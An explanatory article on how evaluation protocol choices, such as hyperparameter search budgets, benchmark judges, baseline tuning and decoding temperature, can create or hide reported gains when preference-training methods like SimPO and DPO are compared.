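# How Evaluation Protocol Choices Create or Hide Reported Gains in AI Alignment Methods

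## What it means for one alignment method to beat another

An alignment method is a training procedure meant to make a language model behave as people want. Most current methods learn from preferences. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training then makes answers like that one more likely. New methods of this kind appear steadily, and the evidence for each is usually a table showing that it scores a few points higher than older methods on a public benchmark.

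*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduced Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) and reported that it outperforms Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the standard method of training directly on preferences, by up to 6.4 points on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark and up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. Both numbers depend on SimPO itself and on the choices people made at each of the many steps that produced them.

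### One comparison from start to finish

The 6.4 comes from a comparison built on Mistral-7B, a base model, meaning it was trained only to continue text. Meng and colleagues first applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trained the model on example answers from UltraChat-200k, a public set of conversations. Both methods start from the resulting SFT model, which can follow instructions.

The researchers then trained one copy of the SFT model with DPO and another with SimPO, using the same preference pairs from the public dataset UltraFeedback. Each preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one of them marked as the winner. The two trained copies differ only in the training objective and in settings such as the learning rate, which the researchers tuned separately for each method.

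Both models then wrote answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. A judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compared each answer with one from a fixed comparison model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gave a probability that the tested model's answer was better. The average of these probabilities over all prompts is the win rate, which was 12.5% for DPO and 20.8% for SimPO. Judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-controlled win rate, which uses regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. On that measure DPO scored 15.1% and SimPO 21.5%, and the difference of 6.4 points is the published gain.

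This gain is the difference between the SimPO and DPO models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, which beat each of them on most prompts. The two models were not compared directly with each other to calculate this number.

### The two training objectives

The older route from preferences to a trained model, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages: fit a reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to earn high scores without drifting far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss can do both jobs. Their derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability of preference:

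$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning answer, $y_l$ the losing answer and $r$ the reward. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The language model that best trades reward against drift has a known mathematical form, and solving that form for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[h(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big], \qquad h(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

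The term $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the answer $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model, so $h$ measures how far training has raised the log-probability of an answer, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model. $Z(x)$ is a normalizing term that is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the DPO loss:

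$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of winning answers more than that of losing answers, with both measured relative to the reference model.

Meng and colleagues objected that no reference model takes part when a trained model writes an answer, so DPO optimizes one quantity and generation depends on another. They checked this on the training data. Among the pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by DPO's own reward, almost half had the losing answer ahead on average log-probability per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The SimPO loss uses that average directly:

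$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a(x,y_w) - a(x,y_l)] - \gamma\big)\Big]$$

Here $a(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / |y|$ is the average log-probability per token, $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $\gamma$ is the target margin by which the winning answer should score above the losing one. Unlike in DPO, $\beta$ only scales the difference in reward, because the loss contains no reference model to stay close to.

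The argument for SimPO is plausible, but the evidence that it works better comes from benchmark scores. Other researchers have since used those scores as a premise. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) ask "Why does SimPO outperform DPO despite apparent simplicity?" and treat the advantage as settled.

### The three benchmarks

Meng and colleagues used three chat benchmarks with these settings:

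| Benchmark | Prompts | Comparison model | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80 | None | GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | Rating from 1 to 10 |

"GPT-4 Turbo" here means one snapshot, gpt-4-1106-preview. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the AlpacaEval prompts are meant to represent what users typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. Arena-Hard has harder, mostly technical prompts that an automated pipeline selected from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Its judge gives what Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page calls "5-level" verdicts, which are finer than a plain win or loss. MT-Bench has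 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up turn, and its judge grades each answer separately.

The argument for trusting such benchmarks is that they track human votes. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, reports 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings. But this agreement is across a broad range of models, and it does not guarantee that the benchmark can correctly rank two models that were trained from the same starting model and score within a few points of each other.

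In 2026 the benchmark names are still in use, but the original judges are gone. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists gpt-4-1106-preview twice, with shutdown dates of 26 March and 23 October 2026, and the standard GPT-4 snapshot also has the October date. Losing the comparison models does little harm because their answers are stored as text, but stored text can't replace a judge, which is needed to evaluate new answers.

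Researchers have responded in different ways. In May 2026, *ξ-DPO* (2026) still used GPT-4 Turbo for AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4 for MT-Bench. *S-SPPO* (2026) reported AlpacaEval 2 under two GPT-4 judges and kept Arena-Hard at v0.1 to match an earlier paper. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) used Llama-3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download and keep, as the judge for Arena-Hard v0.1 and as a second judge for AlpacaEval 2. Arena-Hard 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts. Its judges are GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. The evaluation tool EvalScope uses the retired snapshot as its default judge for AlpacaEval and offers no length-controlled win rate, according to its *alpaca eval* documentation page. Two papers can therefore both report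 "AlpacaEval 2" results while using different judges and different metrics.

### The gain as a function of the protocol

The protocol is everything between the training recipe and the published number that an evaluator could reasonably have done otherwise. A specification, written $c$, is one complete set of protocol choices. If $S_A(c)$ and $S_B(c)$ are the scores of methods A and B under that specification, the gain of A over B is

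$$G(c) = S_A(c) - S_B(c)$$

A headline gain such as "6.4 points" is the value of $G$ at a single $c$. Meng and colleagues published enough results to calculate several other values of $G$. The table shows SimPO's score minus DPO's, in percentage points for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard and in rating points for MT-Bench. The protocol changes along each row, and the training recipe changes down each column. In the Instruct rows, training began from a model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions, and the preference pairs came from that model's own answers.

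| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard v0.1 | MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 6.4 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 5.3 | 9.9 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 3.8 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The 6.4 and the 7.5 come from different starting models, and "up to" marks each as the largest gain in its column. For Llama-3-Instruct, the Arena-Hard gain is only 1.2 points, and the 95% intervals of the two scores overlap for more than half their width (32.0 to 35.9 for SimPO, 30.3 to 34.8 for DPO). However, the researchers led with the length-controlled figure for AlpacaEval 2, when they could have claimed a larger gain of 9.9 points using the raw win rate. The raw gain exceeds the length-controlled gain in exactly the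 three rows where SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's.

$G$ can also change sign depending on the metric, so a reader who sees only one metric may not know that another favors the opposite method. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) compares SimPO with DPO on a Llama-3 model. SimPO has the higher length-controlled win rate (44.01 to 41.84) but the lower raw win rate (37.65 to 39.49). On Gemma 2, SimPO's gain over DPO is 6.2 points with length control and −4.3 without it.

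A manufactured gain appears in the reported specification but not in most defensible ones. An erased gain is real, in that most defensible specifications show it, but the chosen protocol hides it. The last column of the table may show an erased gain. With GPT-4 as judge, SimPO and DPO score the same on MT-Bench for every starting model, which Meng and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's small size and its grading of each answer separately. A team that had run only MT-Bench would have dropped SimPO as no improvement.

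A weak comparison model can have the same effect. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) compared each method's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. DPO won on 770 of 805 prompts and SimPO on 769. The two methods may have been equally good in that experiment, but DPO's win rate was already 95.7%, so no method could have scored even five percentage points higher.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

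Neither kind of gain requires bad faith. The psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions a study leaves open, such as when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude and which measures to combine. Researchers seldom fix all of these in advance. If they try several options and report the one that gives a clear result, they will find effects that do not exist far more often than their stated error rate implies. When it is unclear which option is best, a researcher hoping for a result can sincerely conclude that the option producing one is best.

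Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that a researcher who runs only one analysis can still have a multiple comparisons problem, if different data would have led them to a different and equally reasonable analysis. They call this the garden of forking paths.

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, proposed a variant of DPO and considered testing it on Arena-Hard, but the original judge had been withdrawn. They tried GPT-4.1 as the judge on the models that the SimPO team had released, and the familiar ranking did not hold. SimPO led DPO on v0.1, trailed it slightly on the hard prompts of v2.0, and scored below the plain SFT model on both. They left Arena-Hard out of their main results because the new scores could not be compared with the published ones. The reason is sound, and they printed the scores in an appendix. Still, readers cannot know whether they would have dropped the benchmark if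 the old ranking had reappeared, and quite possibly they don't know either.

The freedom to choose evaluation settings does not always favour the new method. For their Llama-3-Base models, Meng and colleagues used DPO to search for a good sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's word choices are), then applied it to every method. If that choice biased the comparison at all, it probably favoured DPO, the older method.

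### The choices in the order they arise

Anyone repeating the SimPO comparison would have to answer the questions below. If each of the first seven had only two defensible answers, there would be 128 specifications, each with its own value of $G(c)$, before counting the answers to the eighth.

1. How widely to search the training settings of each method, and which score decides the best setting.
2. How many training runs to make, and with which training seeds, the numbers that fix random initialization and the order of the data.
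3. How the trained models generate their answers: temperature, length limit, and the evaluation seed that fixes the random sampling.
4. Which model or person judges the answers, and with what instructions.
5. Which comparison model supplies the opposing answers, and whether to correct for length.
6. How to count ties, turn verdicts into a score and combine several benchmarks.
7. How to calculate the error bars, and whether to allow for the number of comparisons made.
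8. Which of the resulting numbers to put in the abstract.

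## Tuning the competing methods

Anyone who trains a model with DPO or SimPO has to choose several values, including $\beta$ and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. SimPO also requires a margin, $\gamma$. Researchers usually train models with different combinations of these values and keep the one that scores best. The more combinations they try, the higher the best score tends to be. A team that tries many combinations for its own method and few for the older one can therefore report a gain that came from the more extensive search.

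Comparing methods without tuning each one can hide a gain. Meng and colleagues found that the best learning rate differs between preference methods and that the choice of rate strongly affects benchmark scores. If an evaluator ran every method at the same learning rate, one that suits DPO, a better method could look no better than DPO.

### The searches behind the SimPO result

Meng and colleagues suspected that earlier papers had tuned their baselines too little, so they searched settings for every method they compared. All methods had the same batch size, a single pass over the data, and the same four candidate learning rates, from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$. They also listed three values of $\beta$ for DPO, and two values of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$ for SimPO. A full search over these lists would cover 12 settings for DPO and 48 for SimPO.

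The SimPO paper recommends a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. However, the best $\gamma$ in its experiments fell outside that range for two of the four starting models. It was 1.6 for Mistral-Base, which produced the 6.4-point gain, and 0.3 for Mistral-Instruct. These were the highest and lowest values tested, so values further out may work even better. Someone who followed the recommendation on these two models would have missed the settings behind the published scores.

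Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also found in *SimPER* that SimPO's MT-Bench score was highly sensitive to $\gamma$ on several models. They were proposing a rival method with no such hyperparameters in its objective, so they had a reason to look for this weakness, but the result agrees with SimPO's own tuning table.

### The expected best of k trials

Dodge, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, worked out how much a search of a given size is worth. Suppose a researcher draws $k$ settings at random and gets the scores $V_1, \dots, V_k$. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that one random setting scores at most $v$. The best score is at most $v$ only if all $k$ scores are, so

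$$P\big(\max(V_1,\dots,V_k) \le v\big) = F(v)^k, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\max(V_1,\dots,V_k)\big] = \int v \, dF(v)^k$$

Nobody knows $F$ exactly, but a researcher who has already run $N$ trials can estimate it. Sort the scores so that $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(N)}$, and replace $F$ with the share of trials at or below each score. The estimate is then

$$\hat{E}_k = \sum_{j=1}^{N} v_{(j)}\left[\left(\frac{j}{N}\right)^k - \left(\frac{j-1}{N}\right)^k\right]$$

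Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average for any $k$ above one. It is equivalent to drawing $k$ scores with replacement, so one trial can fill several places. Their unbiased version averages the best score over every group of $k$ different trials:

$$\hat{U}_k = \sum_{j=k}^{N} \frac{\binom{j-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}\, v_{(j)}$$

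The fraction is the share of groups in which the $j$-th score is the best. The correction can change which method ranks first. In a simulation with 25 trials for each of two text classifiers, the biased estimate put the wrong classifier ahead at budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

Suppose two methods are equally good. Across random settings, the win rates of both follow the same normal distribution, with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 3 points. Method A gets 4 trials and method B gets 40. The expected best of 4 draws is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of 40 is 2.16. A's best setting should therefore score about 23.1% and B's about 26.5%, so B would appear 3.4 points better only because it had more trials.

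B will also score higher 91% of the time, because the best of all 44 trials is equally likely to be any one of them and 40 of them belong to B. This probability does not depend on the shape of the score distribution, but the size of the gain does. If the scores were spread evenly over a fixed range with the same standard deviation, the expected gain would be 1.8 points.

The same calculation gives a rough check on SimPO. If SimPO and DPO were equally good and the scores from their 48 and 12 settings were independent draws from the same normal distribution, SimPO's best score would beat DPO's 80% of the time and would be 0.6 standard deviations higher on average. For that difference to account for the whole 6.4-point gain, the scores would need a standard deviation of more than 10 points. Neighbouring settings on a grid also tend to give similar scores, so trying 48 of them raises the expected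 best score less than 48 independent draws would. The larger search alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 6.4 points. A standard deviation of 2 points would be enough to explain Llama-3-Instruct's 1.2-point gain on Arena-Hard.

A higher best score can come from better settings or from luck. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) distinguishes the two by comparing scores on validation data, which researchers use to choose a model, with scores on test data. When settings differ in quality, validation scores predict test scores, and more trials produce a better model. If the two scores are barely related, choosing the settings with the best validation score is close to choosing at random. A team that selects settings on the benchmark it reports will count luck as part of its gain. Keeping the best of several training seeds inflates a score in the same way.

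Which method is better can also depend on the number of tuning trials. Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression with a neural network, running 50 random trials of each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets below 10 trials, and the neural network had it for larger ones. A team that ran five trials per method would have reported the opposite result from a team that ran fifty, without either making a mistake.

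### How much DPO depends on its settings

The most detailed measurements for DPO come from Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (October 2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained five sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs from the public dataset Dolci. For DPO, they used the same nine settings at every size, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 $\times10^{-6}$ with $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They added further settings where the results looked promising.

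Every model was scored on eleven benchmarks. Four were chat benchmarks judged by a model: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v2.0, MT-Bench and an Elo rating. The other seven were static benchmarks with fixed answers or scoring rules, such as school mathematics and common-sense questions. Two open models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, separately judged all the chat answers.

An Elo rating turns wins and losses into a single scale, on which a lead of $d$ points means a win probability of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$. At the 4B size, the best and worst DPO settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would beat the worst 84.5% of the time. DPO's improvement over the SFT model was 176 points, or a 73.3% win probability. The worst settings left the model weaker than the SFT model. Poor tuning alone could therefore let a new method beat DPO by more than DPO beats SFT. The true range may be smaller than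 295 points, because each setting had only one training run and noise tends to widen the gap between the highest and lowest of many scores.

To choose among settings without running benchmarks, a researcher might pick the one with the lowest DPO loss on held-out preference pairs. Mahadik and colleagues tested this with a measure called normalized regret:

$$\text{regret}_i = \frac{\max_j Z_j - Z_i}{\max_j Z_j - \min_j Z_j}$$

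Here $Z_i$ is the average score of setting $i$ after putting each benchmark on a common scale. Regret is 0 for the best setting and 1 for the worst. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks, 0.50 on the static ones and 0.53 on all eleven. A random choice would average about 0.5 if the scores were spread evenly between best and worst, so the loss was almost useless for choosing a setting. At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst one for chat.

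Part of the trouble is that $\beta$ appears in the loss itself, which makes losses at different values of $\beta$ hard to compare. But ranking the learning rates separately within each $\beta$ did not fix this. The rank correlation between low loss and the overall benchmark score then ran from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on model size. (A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.)

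The table gives the best learning rate and $\beta$ for each kind of benchmark. Judge agreement is the rank correlation between the two judges' overall chat rankings of the nine shared settings. The last column is the regret from choosing the best of these nine settings on Dolci and using it on UltraFeedback, the dataset from the SimPO comparison.

| Qwen3 size | Settings tried | Best for chat | Best for static | Judge agreement | Regret on UltraFeedback |
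|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 10 | $8\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 | −0.27 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 10 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.02 | $8\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 4B | 18 | $4\times10^{-7}$, 0.01 | $2\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 8B | 15 | $4\times10^{-7}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 17 | $4\times10^{-7}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.02 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

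At 8B and 14B, the best learning rate for the static benchmarks is ten times the best one for chat. A team that tunes DPO for conversation will therefore end up with a different model from a team that tunes it for school mathematics. Rankings of the settings were mostly similar across the chat benchmarks, with average rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.84. They had little in common across the static benchmarks (−0.10 to 0.27), which is partly to be expected because those benchmarks test very different skills.

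Good settings also failed to transfer between models. On chat, the rankings of settings were similar at 0.6B and 1.7B, and so were those at 4B, 8B and 14B, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. The best shared setting at 1.7B, judged on all eleven benchmarks, had a regret of 0.997 when used at 4B. Rankings also differed between model families, with a correlation of −0.40 between Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B.

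Changing the dataset had a similar effect. At 8B and 14B, the best shared setting for one dataset was the worst for the other. On UltraFeedback, the best learning rate at every size was $4\times10^{-6}$, the highest in the shared grid. Meng and colleagues searched DPO learning rates on UltraFeedback only up to $10^{-6}$, the lowest rate in the shared grid. Their starting models were different, so this does not prove that they under-tuned DPO, but a wider search would have been a useful check.

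The two judges agreed closely from 1.7B upward, so the choice of judge probably matters less than the choice of settings when tuning DPO on several chat benchmarks together. Agreement was less stable on single benchmarks, and the correlation between judges was only 0.45 on MT-Bench at 14B. At 0.6B, the judges' overall rankings were slightly opposed, perhaps because the answers were too similar to tell apart. Very small models are therefore a poor choice for saving compute on tuning. These results cover only DPO, and some of the best settings were at the edge of the grid.

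### Best case and typical case

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) distinguished a method's best score after tuning from its score at an ordinary setting. They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, on safety and helpfulness data using DPO, SimPO and their own length-normalized DPO, then scored the answers with a separate reward model.

At their best settings, the three methods nearly tied. SimPO's average score was 2.7% above DPO's, and in direct comparisons SimPO won 51.1% of prompts and DPO 47.5%. Even this small lead may be partly due to the search, which tried 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO but five values of $\beta$ for DPO, with the same learning rates and numbers of passes over the data for both.

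The methods differed more outside their best settings. SimPO and length-normalized DPO scored higher than plain DPO on average across the grid, and many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model. When the researchers compared models at the 75th percentile of each method's grid, DPO's win rate against SimPO fell to 44.3%. They concluded that a user who can run only a few trials should expect better results from SimPO than from DPO, even though the two perform about equally well at their best settings.

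Most results tables support a claim about the best case, such as "SimPO can reach a higher score than DPO." This evidence concerns the typical case, as in "SimPO is easier to get right," and neither claim implies the other. The typical case is also harder to define because it depends on where the researchers set the limits of the grid. Adding a few absurd learning rates would make any method look fragile. Ahrabian and colleagues widened their ranges until the scores levelled off or varied wildly, which is a reasonable rule but not the only one.

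### Weak baselines in reinforcement learning

Recent papers on reinforcement learning (RL) for mathematical reasoning show how careless evaluation of the baseline can inflate reported gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers and found that most reported scores for the starting model well below those from its developers or from standardized evaluations. In quite a few cases, the model scored lower after RL than the starting model did when evaluated correctly. Likely causes include the wrong prompt format, an unsuitable sampling temperature or a poor rule for extracting answers.

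One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, from a starting score of about 49%. Another group had measured 64.3% for the same model before this training. If the trained model's score is correct, the gain over that higher starting score is only about 6 points.

In a LessWrong comment on *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a reader objected that a better evaluation might raise the trained model's score as much as the baseline's, leaving the gain intact. The researchers agreed that someone should evaluate both models in the same way, but as far as they knew, the trained weights had not been released. The objection is sound, because their analysis shows only that the published gains lack support, not that they are false.

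Training the baseline badly has the same effect as evaluating it badly. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that blend SFT and RL into one stage and are reported to beat the usual SFT followed by RL. Several of the papers proposing these methods had trained their SFT baselines with software that contained two bugs. When a batch was processed in pieces, the more serious bug passed only the first piece's update to the optimizer instead of the sum of all the updates. The new methods ran on other software, so this bug lowered only the baseline's scores. Fixing both bugs raised the SFT model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0.

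Tuning choices lowered another SFT baseline by almost as much. SRFT, one of the blended methods, was compared with an SFT baseline trained at a tenth of the learning rate and twice the batch size used in the other papers. When Limozin and colleagues used the other papers' settings, the baseline rose by 5.5 points and SRFT's lead shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1. With a properly trained SFT stage, the usual sequence averaged 57.0 on the mathematics benchmarks, while the best blended method averaged 53.2. SRFT still led on benchmarks outside mathematics. Blended training might also still help if it started from a properly trained SFT model, but Limozin and colleagues did not test this.

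### Choosing a fair budget

The simplest rule is to give each method the same number of trials. This is easy to check, and the expected-best formula applies directly. Twelve trials cover SimPO's options more thinly than DPO's, because SimPO has two numbers to tune in its objective and DPO has one. This is the usual objection to the rule, but SimPO's users face the same burden, so it seems fair for the comparison to include it. The methods should also use the same search procedure. In simulations by Mahadik and colleagues, procedures that learn from earlier trials found better settings than random search when the budget was large enough, so two teams with the same number of trials can still search unequally well.

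Equal compute budgets suit readers who care about how much compute a method needs. A DPO trial takes more compute than a SimPO trial because it also needs the reference model, and RL takes still more because the model must write new answers during training. For the training runs themselves, *FSPO* (2026) sets the same limits on tokens, steps and GPU time for every method and reports what each run used. An equal-compute rule for tuning would also reward stopping bad runs early. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings about 30% of the way through training already resembled the final one, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.90. At 4B, the top setting at that point was also the best at the end. The drawback of an equal-compute rule is that compute use depends on the hardware and how efficient the code is.

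Using published defaults requires no search. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the learning rates that earlier work recommends for each kind of method, and in one experiment gives all methods the same 48 training steps. Relying on defaults leaves the evaluator little freedom to favour one method, and it resembles what many users do. But the evidence on transfer is a strong reason not to rely on them, at least for DPO, because a default that was excellent for one model or dataset can be the worst choice for another.

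A stricter option is to tune only the baseline. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO, a common RL method, with a simpler baseline that fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers. The baseline got 27 tuning runs, while GRPO used one published recipe with no search. If GRPO wins, poor tuning of the baseline can't be the reason, but if GRPO loses, the reason may be that it wasn't tuned.

When researchers make the usual claim that a new method improves on DPO, the best default is probably to give each method the same number of random trials over wide ranges of settings, then choose a setting using some score other than the reported benchmark. They should also publish the score of every trial. Anyone could then calculate the best score to expect from each method with any smaller number of trials, without further training. In the SimPO comparison, for example, a reader could find the best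 score in each group of 12 of SimPO's 48 settings, average those scores, and see how much of the gain over DPO was left.

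## Generating the answers to be judged

After training and tuning, each model writes answers to the benchmark prompts. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one. The evaluator chooses the rule, and the same model can score several points higher under one rule than under another.

A new rule distorts a comparison only if it changes the two methods' scores by different amounts. If it changes method A's score by $\delta_A$ and method B's by $\delta_B$, A's gain over B changes by $\delta_A - \delta_B$. This difference is often nonzero when both models are preference-trained.

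### What the evaluator sets

Temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the software draws that token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At temperature $T=1$, tokens are sampled with the model's own probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the third falls to about 2% at $T=0.5$ and rises to about 16% at $T=1.5$. In the limit as $T$ approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p=0.9$ and $T=1$, the third token is never sampled because the first two already add up to 90%.

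The length limit is the largest number of tokens an answer may have. A tight limit hurts the method that produces longer answers, because the judge sees more of its answers cut off.

A chat template is the set of markers that shows a model where the user's message ends and its own answer begins. A model trained with one template may do worse with another, and the loss can differ between methods. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Meng and colleagues found that DPO lowered the Mistral-Base model's score from 28.1% to 21.8% and SimPO lowered it to 22.2%, while KTO, another preference method, raised it to 38.5%. They suspected that a chat template mismatch, the training data or the hyperparameters might explain some of their GSM8K results, but they did not settle the question.

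A system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation. It can shrink one method's gain over another if it requests behaviour that only the first method has trained into the model.

### Why temperature affects methods differently

Preference training tends to sharpen a model's output distribution, meaning that it concentrates probability on fewer answers. The DPO formulas show why. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference model gives them equal probability, and people prefer the first with probability $q$. Putting DPO's expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry model gives the odds at DPO's optimum:

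$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)} = \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 60% of people prefer the first answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the model gives that answer 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) calls this a vast overrepresentation of the majority preference. Real training runs usually stop short of this optimum, but they move the model toward it.

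For a single two-way choice, sampling at temperature $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$, so the exponent becomes $1/(\beta T)$. In this case, halving $\beta$ in training has the same effect as halving the temperature afterwards. Two models sampled at the same temperature may therefore differ in randomness as much as one model sampled at two temperatures. The formula does not cover SimPO, which has no reference model, and there is no reason to expect SimPO and DPO to produce equally sharp output distributions.

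*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured sharpness with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Aligned models had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. In one public series of checkpoints, SFT cut the factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO, a common RL method, then cut it to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects new preference pairs from the model avoided part of this drop.

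The size of each stage's effect depends on the recipe. For the open model OLMo-2, SFT reduced the branching factor more than DPO did at 7B (42.3% against 20.5%), but less at 13B (14.9% against 25.6%). Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, found that entropy per token fell from 1.175 to 1.055 nats with SFT and to 0.776 with DPO. Liu also found that all ten sampled answers amounted to the same answer on 4.0% of questions after one DPO recipe, but on only 0.5% after another that combined DPO with RL.

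Yang and colleagues then tested accuracy on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, under stricter and looser decoding.

| Model | $T=0.6$, top-p 0.9 | $T=1.0$, top-p 1.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0 | 63.5 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5 | 75.9 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0 | 37.0 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0 | 50.5 | 12.5 |
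| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3 | 59.7 | 6.6 |

At 70B, the instruction-tuned model leads the base model by half a point under the stricter setting and by 12.4 points under the looser one. With the same two models, an evaluator could report that alignment training produced almost no accuracy gain or a large one. The researchers concluded that decoding barely affects aligned models, with changes typically below 10%. That fits two of their three aligned models, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost almost 20% of its score and went from 3.3 points behind the DeepSeek model to 9.2 points behind.

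The same thing happens on chat benchmarks. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy decoding with the average of 16 samples at temperature 1. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B-Instruct led Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 23.7 to 23.5 with greedy decoding, but trailed by 16.1 to 18.4 with sampling. The greedy lead is too small to mean much. It is more telling that sampling lowered Qwen's score by 7.6 points and Llama's by 5.1, while raising Mistral-7B-Instruct's by 0.1.

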